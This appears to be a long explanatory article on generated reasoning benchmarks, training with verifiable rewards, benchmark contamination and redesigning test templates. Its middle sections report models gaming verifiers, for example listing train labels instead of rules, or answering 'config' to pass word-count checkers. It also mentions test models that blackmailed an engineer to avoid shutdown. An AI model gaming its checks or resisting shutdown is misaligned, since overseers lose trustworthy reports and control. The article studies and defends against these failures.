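On AIME 2025, nearly all of the gain came from SFT. Maniparambil and colleagues used an automatic classifier to label each step in the models' solutions. On OlymMATH-Hard, the untrained model averaged 2.8 steps per solution and almost never checked its work. After SFT on puzzles, it averaged 19.6 steps, including four checks and two tentative hypotheses. The model already had the necessary mathematical knowledge, and it seems to have learned a way of working that helped it in mathematics too. It may have learned this more from DeepSeek Reasoner's style than from the puzzles. SFT on DeepSeek Reasoner's solutions to an unrelated task would be a useful control.

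Ordinary RLVR then narrowed the model's approach. Its longest runs of uninterrupted calculation and checking roughly doubled, but it proposed hypotheses 70% less often and backtracked 80% less often. Backtracking is rarely useful once a model can solve the training puzzles, but it may be necessary on an unfamiliar problem. The novelty bonus gives extra reward to correct solutions that the SFT model would have been unlikely to write. With this bonus, the model backtracked as often as it had before RLVR and proposed hypotheses about 60% as often.

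The researchers attribute the higher score to this recovery, but they have little direct evidence. Among the 16 problems that only the novelty version solved, its characteristic patterns of backtracking and recovery appeared in 3 of 24 successful attempts. A comparison with the puzzle results is more informative. The ordinary version did better on the training task, solving an average of 64% of new puzzles across the four types compared with the novelty version's 57%, but it scored lower in mathematics.

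### Fifty generators at once

In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) examined more systematically how mastering a task relates to benefiting from it. They built 50 generators for areas such as logic, planning, grammar and code, and trained small models on the answers with SFT. These examples made up 20% of the training text, and the rest was ordinary text and instruction data.

A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 41.7 on DROP, a reading test that often requires counting or arithmetic, compared with 33.1 for a model given the same training without generated puzzles. Scores on three other reasoning tests rose by only 0.6 to 1.7 points. Training on three other collections of generated tasks, including Reasoning Gym, lowered the score on one of those tests, a set of algorithmic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, so breadth alone was not enough to produce these gains.

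The researchers also trained a small model on one Reasoning Gym task at a time. After 300 updates, it had a reward of at least 0.9 on 6 of the 95 tasks and at most 0.05 on 45 of them. Training on tasks where it made little progress generally didn't help on other tasks. Transfer was best from tasks where its final reward was intermediate, rather than from fully saturated ones. Sileo and colleagues suggest that saturation may only mean the model has mastered a narrow range of outputs.

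That is plausible, but six saturated tasks are a small sample, and they differ from the others in many ways besides their final reward. A task that a tiny model masters in 300 updates may have been too easy to teach it much. A better test would vary the difficulty of one generator and compare transfer at each setting.

*Reasoning Core* also complicates the case for written reasoning. For parsing and finding routes through graphs, it compared short answers with step-by-step records of a correct algorithm. Even when shortened, the records were worse training data on two measures: how well the model predicted the answers to other reasoning questions, and how well it predicted ordinary web text. Neither measure let the model reason at greater length before answering. The records also listed every operation of a solver, whereas DeepSeek Reasoner tries ideas and checks them. The results can therefore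 both be right, but they rule out the simple advice that more steps make better training data.

Bugs in a task generator also do more harm in training than in testing. Sileo and colleagues audited Reasoning Gym and confirmed serious faults in 13 of its 105 tasks, including a scorer that gave full marks to any non-empty answer. In a test, such a fault distorts one score, but under RLVR it teaches the model that any non-empty answer is acceptable.

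### Near-copies of the test

Models can also be trained on test-like items by accident, because a developer who removes exact copies of test questions from the training data may leave close equivalents behind. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call these semantic duplicates. A model that learns to solve one can also solve the test item, even if the wording is completely different. In the published training data of Olmo 3, they found semantic duplicates of every item in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Standard filters, even in combination, would have removed fewer than 1% of the duplicate pairs.

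To measure the effect, they trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on the other half. The training data included worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. Some results on the unseen half, with a related benchmark as a control (in %):

| Benchmark | Training | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | none | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | exact duplicates | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | semantic duplicates, most varied | 87.9 | 29.8 |
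| ZebraLogic | none | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | exact duplicates | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | semantic duplicates, most altered | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| MBPP | none | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | semantic duplicates | 53.6 | 67.0 |

MuSR consists of murder mysteries and other stories built around generated trees of facts. After training on duplicates of half the test, the model improved as much on the unseen half, so it must have learned something that the stories share. Training on non-duplicate texts that an embedding model rated as similar made hardly any difference. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, by contrast, training on exact duplicates helped moderately, training on semantic duplicates helped barely or not at all, and training on the most heavily altered versions lowered the score. The ZebraLogic results are hard to trust, because Olmo 3's original training data already contained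 about half of the test.

Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow when it extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. They acknowledge that their controls are weak. TrueDetective, the control for MuSR, is so hard that Olmo 3 scores close to chance with or without training, so a modest improvement in this kind of reasoning might not show up there. The control for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, and there is little reason to expect training on logic-grid puzzles to improve scores on those. Only MBPP had a suitable control, a similar set of programming tasks called HumanEval, and the score there rose by almost 12 points. The experiments clearly show that training on near-copies of benchmark items raises scores on unseen items from the same benchmark, but they don't establish that the gains are limited to that benchmark.

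In a further experiment, the researchers put four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items among 10,000 training examples, a rate they consider realistic. After ten passes, three models trained on this data scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen items than models trained on clean data. The rate of four in 10,000 is for a single item. All the duplicates together made up 5% of the training data, which is the more relevant figure for the unseen items because they had no duplicates of their own. The researchers took the rate from MBPP because they found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the clean model got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

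The same problem affects tests of behaviour. Anthropic found that models sometimes acted badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on cases like the test improved behaviour on the test but not in separate audits. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the research, training on good responses reduced blackmail from 22% to 15%, and adding ethical deliberation to the same responses reduced it to 3%. Training on 3 million tokens in which an AI advises people on their own dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens that imitated the test. The advice data could not teach the model to recognise the test scenario, because the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma in those conversations.

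### What separates the outcomes

Shortcuts in the training data are the most likely reason some skills carried over and others didn't, but these comparisons don't isolate their effect. Sarangi and Salam used the same 7-billion-parameter model as Zhong and colleagues, and both groups used RLVR with written reasoning, so neither model size nor the choice of reinforcement learning explains the difference in transfer. The most obvious difference is the training data. All three of Sarangi and Salam's training sets failed the audit for shortcuts, while OpenToM passed. But OpenToM also has more varied stories and asks about attitudes as well as locations, and the two groups tested transfer on different datasets.

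The work on SimpleLogic comes closest to a controlled experiment. Zhang and colleagues removed one cue from the training puzzles without changing the task, and BERT then did better on puzzles from a different sampler, so removing a shortcut can improve transfer, at least for a small model.

Training on answers alone seems most harmful when the model sees nothing else. SFT on theory-of-mind answers sharply reduced GSM8K scores, and SFT on OpenToM reduced accuracy on ToMATO. In *Reasoning Core*, bare answers made up only a fifth of the training text, and general knowledge scores held steady. Written reasoning offers some protection, because a model that still works through problems can do the same on other tasks. But Sarangi and Salam's models wrote out their reasoning and still failed to improve on OpenToM.

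How closely the test resembles the training data also explains some of the disagreement. Lu and colleagues found transfer to ToMi, which closely resembles Hi-ToM, while Sarangi and Salam found none to OpenToM, which doesn't. Tracking where an object was when someone left a room is useful only in stories of that kind. Puzzle training helped with mathematics, even though the two are much less alike, probably because checking and backtracking are useful in both and the model already knew the mathematics.

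A direct test would take little effort. One could train one copy of a model on Nora stories in which she always leaves before the coin moves, train a second copy on stories in which she stays half the time, and test both on the same stories by human writers. The generator, wording and amount of training would be identical, so any difference in their results would come from the plot.

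## When the benchmark's checker becomes the training reward

The proposed experiment with two sets of Nora stories would vary the plot but keep the verifier fixed, and in RLVR the verifier matters just as much. Suppose it accepts any output that contains the name of the right container. Then "the drawer or the bag" always passes. Few models answer like that in a test, but in training, a model that does so once by chance gets the full reward, and each reward makes it more likely to answer that way again.

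Let *f* be the share of wrong outputs that a verifier accepts and *m* the share of right outputs that it rejects. A model with true accuracy *p* gets an average score of

*f* + (1 − *f* − *m*)*p*

If both error rates are 2%, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 78.8%, which is close enough for most purposes. If the errors are random, training should work too, because a right output still earns more reward on average than a wrong one. But if the accepted 2% of wrong outputs all name both containers, training can push *f* from 2% to nearly 100%.

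*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. Some models tolerate fewer random errors, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

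Errors that a model can learn to exploit are more dangerous. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) added such errors to a verifier for arithmetic tasks built with Reasoning Gym. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate verifier. When it accepted them only 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the error at all; a model that is usually right gets more reward from trying to solve the task than from an exploit that works half the time.

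Researchers disagree about how much RLVR adds to the problem. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one account in which models inherit their hacks from earlier training and another in which RLVR amplifies them. Much of the disagreement disappears once the checker's random errors are separated from its exploitable ones, but models may not exploit even a systematic error. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, incomplete unit tests for programming tasks inflated the training reward without affecting accuracy on held-out tests, and the errors that the incomplete tests accepted did not become more common over 800 steps.

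### Rules about trains, and lists of trains

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) investigates an error that nobody planted. It uses generated puzzles that describe the cars of several trains and label each train as eastbound or westbound. The model must find a short logical rule that separates the two groups. In a minimal example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A correct answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car.

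The verifier applies the proposed rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks the resulting labels. It doesn't compare the rule with a stored answer, because the same rule can be written in many ways. An output that merely states that train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound therefore also passes. Such an output clearly doesn't do the task, because the prompt asks for a pattern in the trains' attributes, and a list of labels contains no rule that could be applied to other trains.

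Isomorphic perturbation testing catches these lists by checking the same output twice, first on the original puzzle and then on a copy in which every train and car has a new name but the same attributes. The red-car rule still works on the copy, but a statement about train0 no longer applies to anything. An output that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut. Unlike the tests that change the numbers in word problems, this method needs no second answer from the model, so chance and harder arithmetic can't explain a difference between the two results.

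The researchers gave each model 1,000 puzzles. These are some results for the hardest 250 (in %), where the last column adds the first two:

| Model | Passed both checks | Passed only the original check | Score with the original check alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 0.4 | 50 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44 | 24 | 68 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8 | 0 | 8 |
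| GPT-5 nano | 3 | 74 | 77 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the original check alone, GPT-5 nano would have the highest score in the table, although it found a real rule for only 3% of the puzzles. Some outputs listed the eastbound trains. Others wrote the list as a rule, for example that a train is eastbound if it has one of several named cars.

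GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the three Ministral-3 models, none of which is thought to have had RLVR, took no shortcuts on the 1,000 puzzles. Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR. But RLVR doesn't always produce it, since OLMo-3 7B, OLMo-3 32B and GPT-5 mini at low effort took no shortcuts either. The researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, so the OLMo models, whose training is public, make a better comparison. OLMo-3.1 32B had the same training as OLMo-3 32B but with a longer period of RLVR, and it took 13 shortcuts, compared with 0 for OLMo-3 32B.

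The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, one with the original check as its reward and one with the check on renamed puzzles. In the first run, the scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original check kept rising while the score on the renamed puzzles levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

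The comparison used one run per verifier on one fairly small model, but the two runs differed only in the reward. A shortcut can still pass the stricter check because renaming leaves the attributes unchanged. A "rule" that fully described each eastbound train by the colours and lengths of its cars could pass both checks without capturing any general pattern. Applying the rule to new trains would reveal this failure.

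### From IFEval to one-word answers

The same problem developed over several years in instruction following. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a short program can check. The instructions are of 25 types, such as writing at least a given number of words, avoiding commas or mentioning a keyword. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts.

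The designers worried mostly about rejecting correct responses. A model might end an email with the required sentence but put it in bold, and the added asterisks would break an exact match. The designers therefore also reported a looser score, which accepts a response if it passes with the asterisks, the first line or the last line removed. They noted that this score accepts some wrong responses, such as one that meets a word limit only without its first line.

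Neither score depends on whether the response answers the question. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, but the checker only tests whether the response has fewer than 487 words, so a wrong answer such as "Napoleon" would pass. This gap was tolerable when the models being tested normally tried to answer.

By 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built IFBench, a benchmark with 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it, and the researchers concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types.

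The lower scores alone don't prove this, because the new constraints were meant to be challenging. But at least one developer had generated training data from IFEval's own list of constraints, and the researchers' training experiments also support their conclusion. Models trained on the IFEval constraints with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20, consistently did worse on IFEval than models trained with the same numbers.

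Pyatkin and colleagues then used the checkers as rewards to train Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on IFEval's constraints and 29 new ones that don't appear in IFBench. Its score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, so the training carried over to unfamiliar constraints. But on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges responses to ordinary requests, its score fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

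In one of their examples of what could go wrong, the prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and requires at least 972 words, some highlighting and the words "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview". The response repeats those five words in bold over and over and never mentions flowers. When the researchers added a reward model, which scores general quality, to the checkers, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score dropped back to 30.

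Current models have the same weakness. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, had three strong language models rate how well responses to IFBench prompts answered the underlying request. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 out of 10 on one prompt with no constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which satisfied the checker but scored 2.00.

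Some loss of quality is unavoidable when a constraint is awkward, so this comparison doesn't prove that training caused the loss. The researchers therefore trained five small models, or versions of them, with the checkers as rewards. On average, the share of constraints satisfied rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had satisfied the constraints before training. The constraints can't explain that loss, because the model had already met them with a better answer. For example, when asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, the untrained model gave a proper explanation that passed, while the trained model replied "config".

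Their correction, CALIF, uses the original model to estimate whether a response is a plausible answer to the request. It hides the constraints and calculates ℓ, the average log-probability that the original model assigns to each token of the response. A reply such as "config" gets a very low value. Two of the original model's own responses set the limits: ℓ₀ is the value for its response to the request with constraints, and ℓ₁ the value for its response without them. If *r* is the checkers' reward, the new reward is normally

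- *r* if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- *r* + 0.1 if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and *r* is above zero
- 0 if ℓ is above ℓ₁

The upper limit may seem odd, since it penalises responses for being too probable. Results for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, show why it is there:

| Reward | Constraints satisfied (%) | Quality (1–10) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checkers only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
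| Checkers plus a bonus that grows with probability | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |

Rewarding probability without a limit led the models to a different hack, repeating phrases, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. With both limits, the five models satisfied 34.6% of constraints on average, with a quality of 4.59. CALIF kept less than half of the gain in constraints satisfied but lost no quality. It also improved 40 of 45 scores on three benchmarks that grade content as well as form, while training with the checkers alone improved 14.

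In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) found the same collapse in an independent experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the data from Pyatkin and colleagues, and its median answer shrank from 114 words to 18 as the reward reached its maximum. When asked for a chapter of an alternative history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appears more than four times, the model answered "China" and got full marks.

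Their own training data contains requests for documents, with requirements about content such as explaining a tournament's origins. A language model judges whether each section meets them. Answers stayed several hundred words long after training with this reward. But the judge is a weak verifier. It accepted 45 of 78 responses that human raters had rejected, so a model trained for longer might well learn to exploit it.

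Combining checkers with a judge has worked elsewhere too. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) used code to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model to judge requirements such as style. Training with this reward raised a version of Tülu 3 from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval and from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval. It had more room to improve on AlpacaEval because it started much lower than the Tülu model whose score fell. The constraints were probably also easier to reconcile with the requests, because the researchers derived most of them from existing good responses.

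### Right answers without useful reasoning

A verifier can also judge every answer correctly and still give the model no incentive to reason well. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 Reasoning Gym tasks and measured whether its written reasoning mattered.

Their first measure, causal importance, cuts the reasoning off after each token and makes the model answer at once. If *p*ₖ is the probability of the model's final answer after *k* tokens of reasoning, and *p*ₜ its probability after all *T* tokens, then

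causal importance = average over *k* of JS(*p*ₖ, *p*ₜ)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A value near zero means the model had settled on its answer before it started reasoning. For the other measure, sufficiency, GPT-4o-mini receives the reasoning with the answer removed, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times.

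RLVR generally raised accuracy, but the causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer directly scored about 5 points higher than one trained to reason. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason scored 18 points higher. Where the model didn't need its explanations to answer correctly, training did not reward keeping them useful, as with the small models trained on theory-of-mind stories.

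This is harmless if the target skill is producing the answer, but not if people rely on the explanation to check it. It can also limit accuracy. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, the researchers used SFT on o3-mini's explanations, without the final answers, before RLVR. With 64 or 512 explanations per task, accuracy after RLVR was roughly 50% to 63%, compared with about 30% without this step. The model had evidently lacked a better method, which RLVR alone didn't find.

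Adding either measure to the reward made the reasoning more useful without reducing accuracy. The gains in sufficiency remained when the researchers removed any restatement of the question from the reasoning, so the model had not simply learned to copy the question. But a model can also learn to exploit such a measure. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a task whose rules exist as code, so a program could check every explanation exactly. In every repetition, training on a cruder measure of sufficiency produced a lower true reward than training on the exact check.

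### What a verifier needs before it becomes a reward

The reward has to depend on everything the training is supposed to improve. If a model is supposed to answer the request, it must get less reward when the answer is missing, however well the response fits the format. Checking only the final answer isn't enough if the reasoning matters, as the solution hacks in mathematics and chemistry also showed.

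The verifier should also reject deliberate attempts to pass without doing the task. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends generating such attempts before training and comparing the verifier's decisions with those of a stricter one. Obvious attempts to try include an empty response, a list of the given labels, the required keywords alone and an answer that names every option. These would have exposed the Reasoning Gym scorer that gave full marks to any non-empty answer. A verifier that rejects every attempt tested may still accept others.

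A checker's verdict shouldn't depend on changes that don't matter to the task, such as renaming the trains or writing an answer in an equivalent form. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers equal in value to the correct one. Wrong rejections usually do less damage than wrong acceptances that a model can exploit, but they also shape its behaviour. One model learned to answer in Chinese because its verifier rejected answers in English.

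Finally, the verifier must stay accurate as the model's outputs change. In a study outside reinforcement learning, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong outputs from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Developers therefore need to run a stricter check, separate from the reward, on the model's outputs throughout training. For the train puzzles, that check revealed the problem around step 250.

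Reward hacks are easier to detect than to remove. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes correcting the training with accurate labels for a sample of responses, which reduced hacking in simple simulated problems. In the arithmetic tasks with planted errors, using an accurate verifier every tenth step was enough to make an otherwise permanent plateau temporary. Preventing a complete collapse required using the accurate verifier every second step, and the model still kept producing the trigger.

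## How to redesign a template so that it measures the target skill

On the original Nora stories, even a perfect verifier would give full marks to a model that only looks for the word "think". The remedy is to change which questions the generator asks and how the answers add up to a score. In order, the designer should:

1. state the target skill, and list the rules that could stand in for it
2. build matched items on which the skill and those rules give different answers
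3. give credit only for whole groups of matched items
4. split training and test data by template instead of by item
5. add difficulty settings
6. run the rival rules on the new items
7. decide in advance when to revise or retire the test.

### The skill and its rivals

Labels such as "reasoning" are too vague to design a template from. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney et al., 2026) points out that a "poetry" benchmark may never ask for a haiku, and that "instruction-following" benchmarks often test an arbitrary mix of skills. For the Nora stories, a usable statement of the target skill would be that the model can name the container where the coin is and the one where Nora thinks it is, given who enters, who leaves and who moves the coin between closed containers.

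The designer then lists rules that would earn points without this skill. Some are obvious from the template, such as naming the first container. A language model can propose more, as in the audit by Zhong and colleagues.

A rival strategy is much harder to exclude if it answers every belief question correctly. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, examined the internal workings of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on false-belief stories and on matched tasks about outdated photographs. The same group of attention heads (components that move information between words) tracked the mismatch with reality in both, even though photographs have no beliefs. The model seems to rely on a general mechanism for detecting that a record differs from the world, although the researchers leave open whether it also does something specific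 to beliefs.

No arrangement of Nora, the coin and the bag can separate these explanations, because an out-of-date belief is also an out-of-date record. To make claims about minds, a designer needs different questions, perhaps about what people want. Otherwise, the designer should claim only that the test measures whether a model keeps track of who saw what. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about an earlier false-belief test, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) similarly asked for controls against further explanations such as associative learning, which researchers on animal behaviour have long had to rule out.

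### Matched items and group scores

Two facts should determine the answer to a Nora question: whether she was in the room when the coin moved, and whether the question is about her belief or about reality. In the original stories the first fact never varied. The repaired generator writes all four combinations with the same names, object and containers, in equal numbers:

| Nora when the coin moves | Question | Correct answer | Always first | Always last | First if "think", otherwise last |
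|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| away | belief | first | right | wrong | right |
| away | reality | last | wrong | right | right |
| in the room | belief | last | wrong | right | wrong |
| in the room | reality | last | wrong | right | right |
| **Average** | | | **25%** | **75%** | **75%** |
| **All four right** | | | **0%** | **0%** | **0%** |

On the original stories, the three rules scored 90%, 10% and 100%. The repair weakened the two strong rules but made "always last", which had scored 10%, fairly accurate. Removing one cue often creates another, and a designer who looked only at the average might not notice.

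Paired scoring gives credit only if the model gets all four items in a group right. Each of the three rules fails at least one item in every group, so each scores zero. Guessing between the two containers passes one group in 16. Paired scoring also penalizes random errors more heavily. A model that understands the task but gets 2% of items wrong at random passes only 92% of groups. It therefore makes sense to publish the accuracy for each row as well, to distinguish a model that fails only when Nora stays in the room from one that makes errors on any row.

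The longer rule that also looks for "leaves" in the story still passes all four items. To defeat it, the designer can add a story in which Nora leaves but comes back in time to see the move. A rule that also checks for "returns" would survive this, so it is better to vary the order of events more thoroughly. These are the results for the belief question:

| Order of events | Where Nora thinks the coin is | First if "leaves" | First if "leaves" but no "returns" |
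|---|---|---|---|
| coin moves | last | right | right |
| Nora leaves, coin moves | first | right | right |
| Nora leaves, Nora returns, coin moves | last | wrong | right |
| Nora leaves, coin moves, Nora returns | first | right | wrong |
| coin moves, Nora leaves | last | wrong | wrong |

A rule could still check whether Nora leaves in the sentence just before the move. Putting an unrelated sentence between her exit and the move in some stories defeats this rule. Other rules will always be possible, but the ones that still work get longer and closer to the target skill. A rule that has to find Nora's last exit or entrance before the move already does the tracking described in the skill statement, so the designer can reasonably stop there. With both questions for each order of events, a group has ten items, and the model with 2% random slips passes 82% of groups. Larger groups exclude more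 rules, but random slips make the model fail more of them.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) uses a very similar design. In one of its 40 tasks, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and Sam reads the label without looking inside. In three control stories, Sam has a true belief because she looks in the bag first, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. Assuming that the character is always mistaken fails all three. Each story also has a version with popcorn and chocolate swapped, so a model can't pass by favoring one word. Each of the eight stories has two questions, and a model must answer all 16 correctly to get credit for the task.

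ChatGPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks in 2023, and ChatGPT-3.5 solved 20%. Scores were higher before Kosinski revised the stories and added the controls. The bag's label still had some influence on ChatGPT-4, even on a control it passed. After Sam had looked inside the bag and seen popcorn, the model had her report chocolate in 11.5% of 1,000 sampled answers. The main scores don't reflect this because they come from runs with minimal randomness.

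### Why balanced answers are not enough

A more familiar fix is to make every answer equally common. In the four-item design, the first container is correct a quarter of the time. The designer could balance the answers by sampling the top row half the time and each of the other rows a sixth of the time. "Always first" and "always last" would then both score 50%, but the "think" rule's score would rise from 75% to 83%, because it fails only in the third row.

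No other proportions solve the problem. "Always last" fails only in the first row, the "think" rule only in the third, and a rule that names the first container whenever Nora leaves fails only in the second. If *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are the shares of these rows, the average scores of the three rules add up to

(1 − *w*₁) + (1 − *w*₂) + (1 − *w*₃) ≥ 2

so at least one of them must score 67% or more. Under paired scoring, all three score zero whatever the proportions, as long as every group is complete.

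*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) makes the same point with four training examples for judging sentiment. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the answer. But a model can memorise the four pairs and then get "not very good" wrong, because it has learned that "very good" is positive.

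Balancing pairs of words as well would remove the relationship the model is supposed to learn. Suppose the task is to output 1 if exactly one of two digits is 1. The two digits together determine the answer, though neither predicts it alone. Balancing the pairs would mean giving each pair both answers equally often, which would leave nothing to learn. In the Nora stories, the model should likewise use the combination of her presence and the type of question.

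Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that balancing can remove every misleading cue while keeping the useful ones. They also describe an arms race in which researchers filter out easy items and larger models then find subtler cues. Later models raised the best score on HellaSwag, a test built with such filtering, from 47% to 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument is mainly about training data in ordinary language, where a rough association such as "people like gifts" is worth learning. The SimpleLogic study raised a related difficulty for generated puzzles, where designers can balance only the features they have thought of. Paired scoring has this weakness too, since a group of items defeats only rules that fail on at least one of them, but it doesn't require the designer to remove every cue from the data.

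### Contrast sets and SenseMath

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts edit test items from ten datasets by hand, usually just enough to change the right answer. They grouped each original item with its edited versions in a contrast set, and called a model consistent on that set only if it got every item right.

On film reviews, BERT got 93.8% of the originals and 84.2% of the edited versions right, and it got both versions right in 77.8% of pairs. That last figure is about as low as it could be given the other two, so BERT almost never got both versions wrong. In nearly every failed pair, it must have given both reviews the same verdict, although the edit had reversed the opinion.

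To check whether the edited items were harder, members of the team answered items that others had edited. Their accuracy on film reviews barely changed, from 94.3% to 93.9%. On Quoref, a reading test about what phrases refer to, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so greater difficulty may explain nearly half of the model's drop.

Each edit to a test example usually took one to three minutes. Gardner and colleagues thought programs could rarely make such edits, because working out the new answer generally requires a model that can already do the task. A templated generator avoids this problem because it computes the answer from the values it sampled. Gardner and colleagues also warned that contrast sets can show that a model lacks a skill but can't confirm that it has one.

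*SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang et al., 2026) uses program-generated matched items to test whether a model notices when numbers allow a quick method, such as working out 98 × 34 as 100 × 34 − 2 × 34. (The paper calls these methods shortcuts, but here they are the target skill.) Each of the 400 templates has a version where the method works well, one where it helps a little, and a control where it doesn't apply, such as 47 × 40. Each version comes in four number lengths, for a total of 4,800 items.

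A model can have the highest average accuracy in a test even if it gives the same answer to every problem. In one part of the study, the researchers asked five models whether a problem could be solved much faster with mental arithmetic. Overall accuracy ranged from 61% for Llama-3.1-8B to 66% for GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4o-mini had answered yes every time, so it was right on all the problems with a quick method and wrong on all the controls. Under paired scoring it would get zero. Llama-3.1-8B got 21% of the controls right, so it could score at most 21%.

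The controls also change the interpretation of another experiment, in which a prompt encouraged models to use number sense. On eight-digit problems with a quick method, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose from 80% to 95%, but it rose even more on the controls, from 65% to 83%, so the prompt must have helped in some way other than by encouraging number sense. It also asked for brief reasoning, and the experiment cut answers off after 512 tokens, so perhaps more of the calculations fitted within the limit. Qwen3-30B's results are better evidence of number sense, since it gained 17 points where a quick method worked and only 5 on the controls.

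### Splitting by template

The Nora generator can write more than a million stories, but training a model on some and testing it on the rest does not rule out shortcuts, because a rule that works on one half will work on the other. For example, training on near-copies of half the MuSR stories raised accuracy on the other half by more than 20 points.

The designer should write many different scenes that require the same skill. For example, a colleague could be offline when somebody changes the meeting room, or a neighbour could move a spare key. Before the program generates anything, the designer should assign each scene, with all its matched versions, to either the training set or the test set. Margins of error should also be calculated by scene, because answers to items from the same scene tend to be correlated (the design effect).

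A second kind of split omits one order of events from the training data. If no training story has Nora leave and return before the move, a model that has learned to react to the word "leaves" should fail on test stories where she does, while a model that tracks who is in the room should still answer correctly.

### Making items harder

Difficulty settings keep a test useful for longer, but they should make the target skill harder to apply without requiring a different one. SenseMath adds digits while keeping the quick method the same. For example, 11/12 is larger than 10/11 because it is closer to 1, and the same reasoning works for 1111/1112 and 1110/1111. With ordinary step-by-step prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on problems with a quick method still fell from 99% at two digits to 74% at sixteen. It often calculated the long way, which leaves more room for mistakes.

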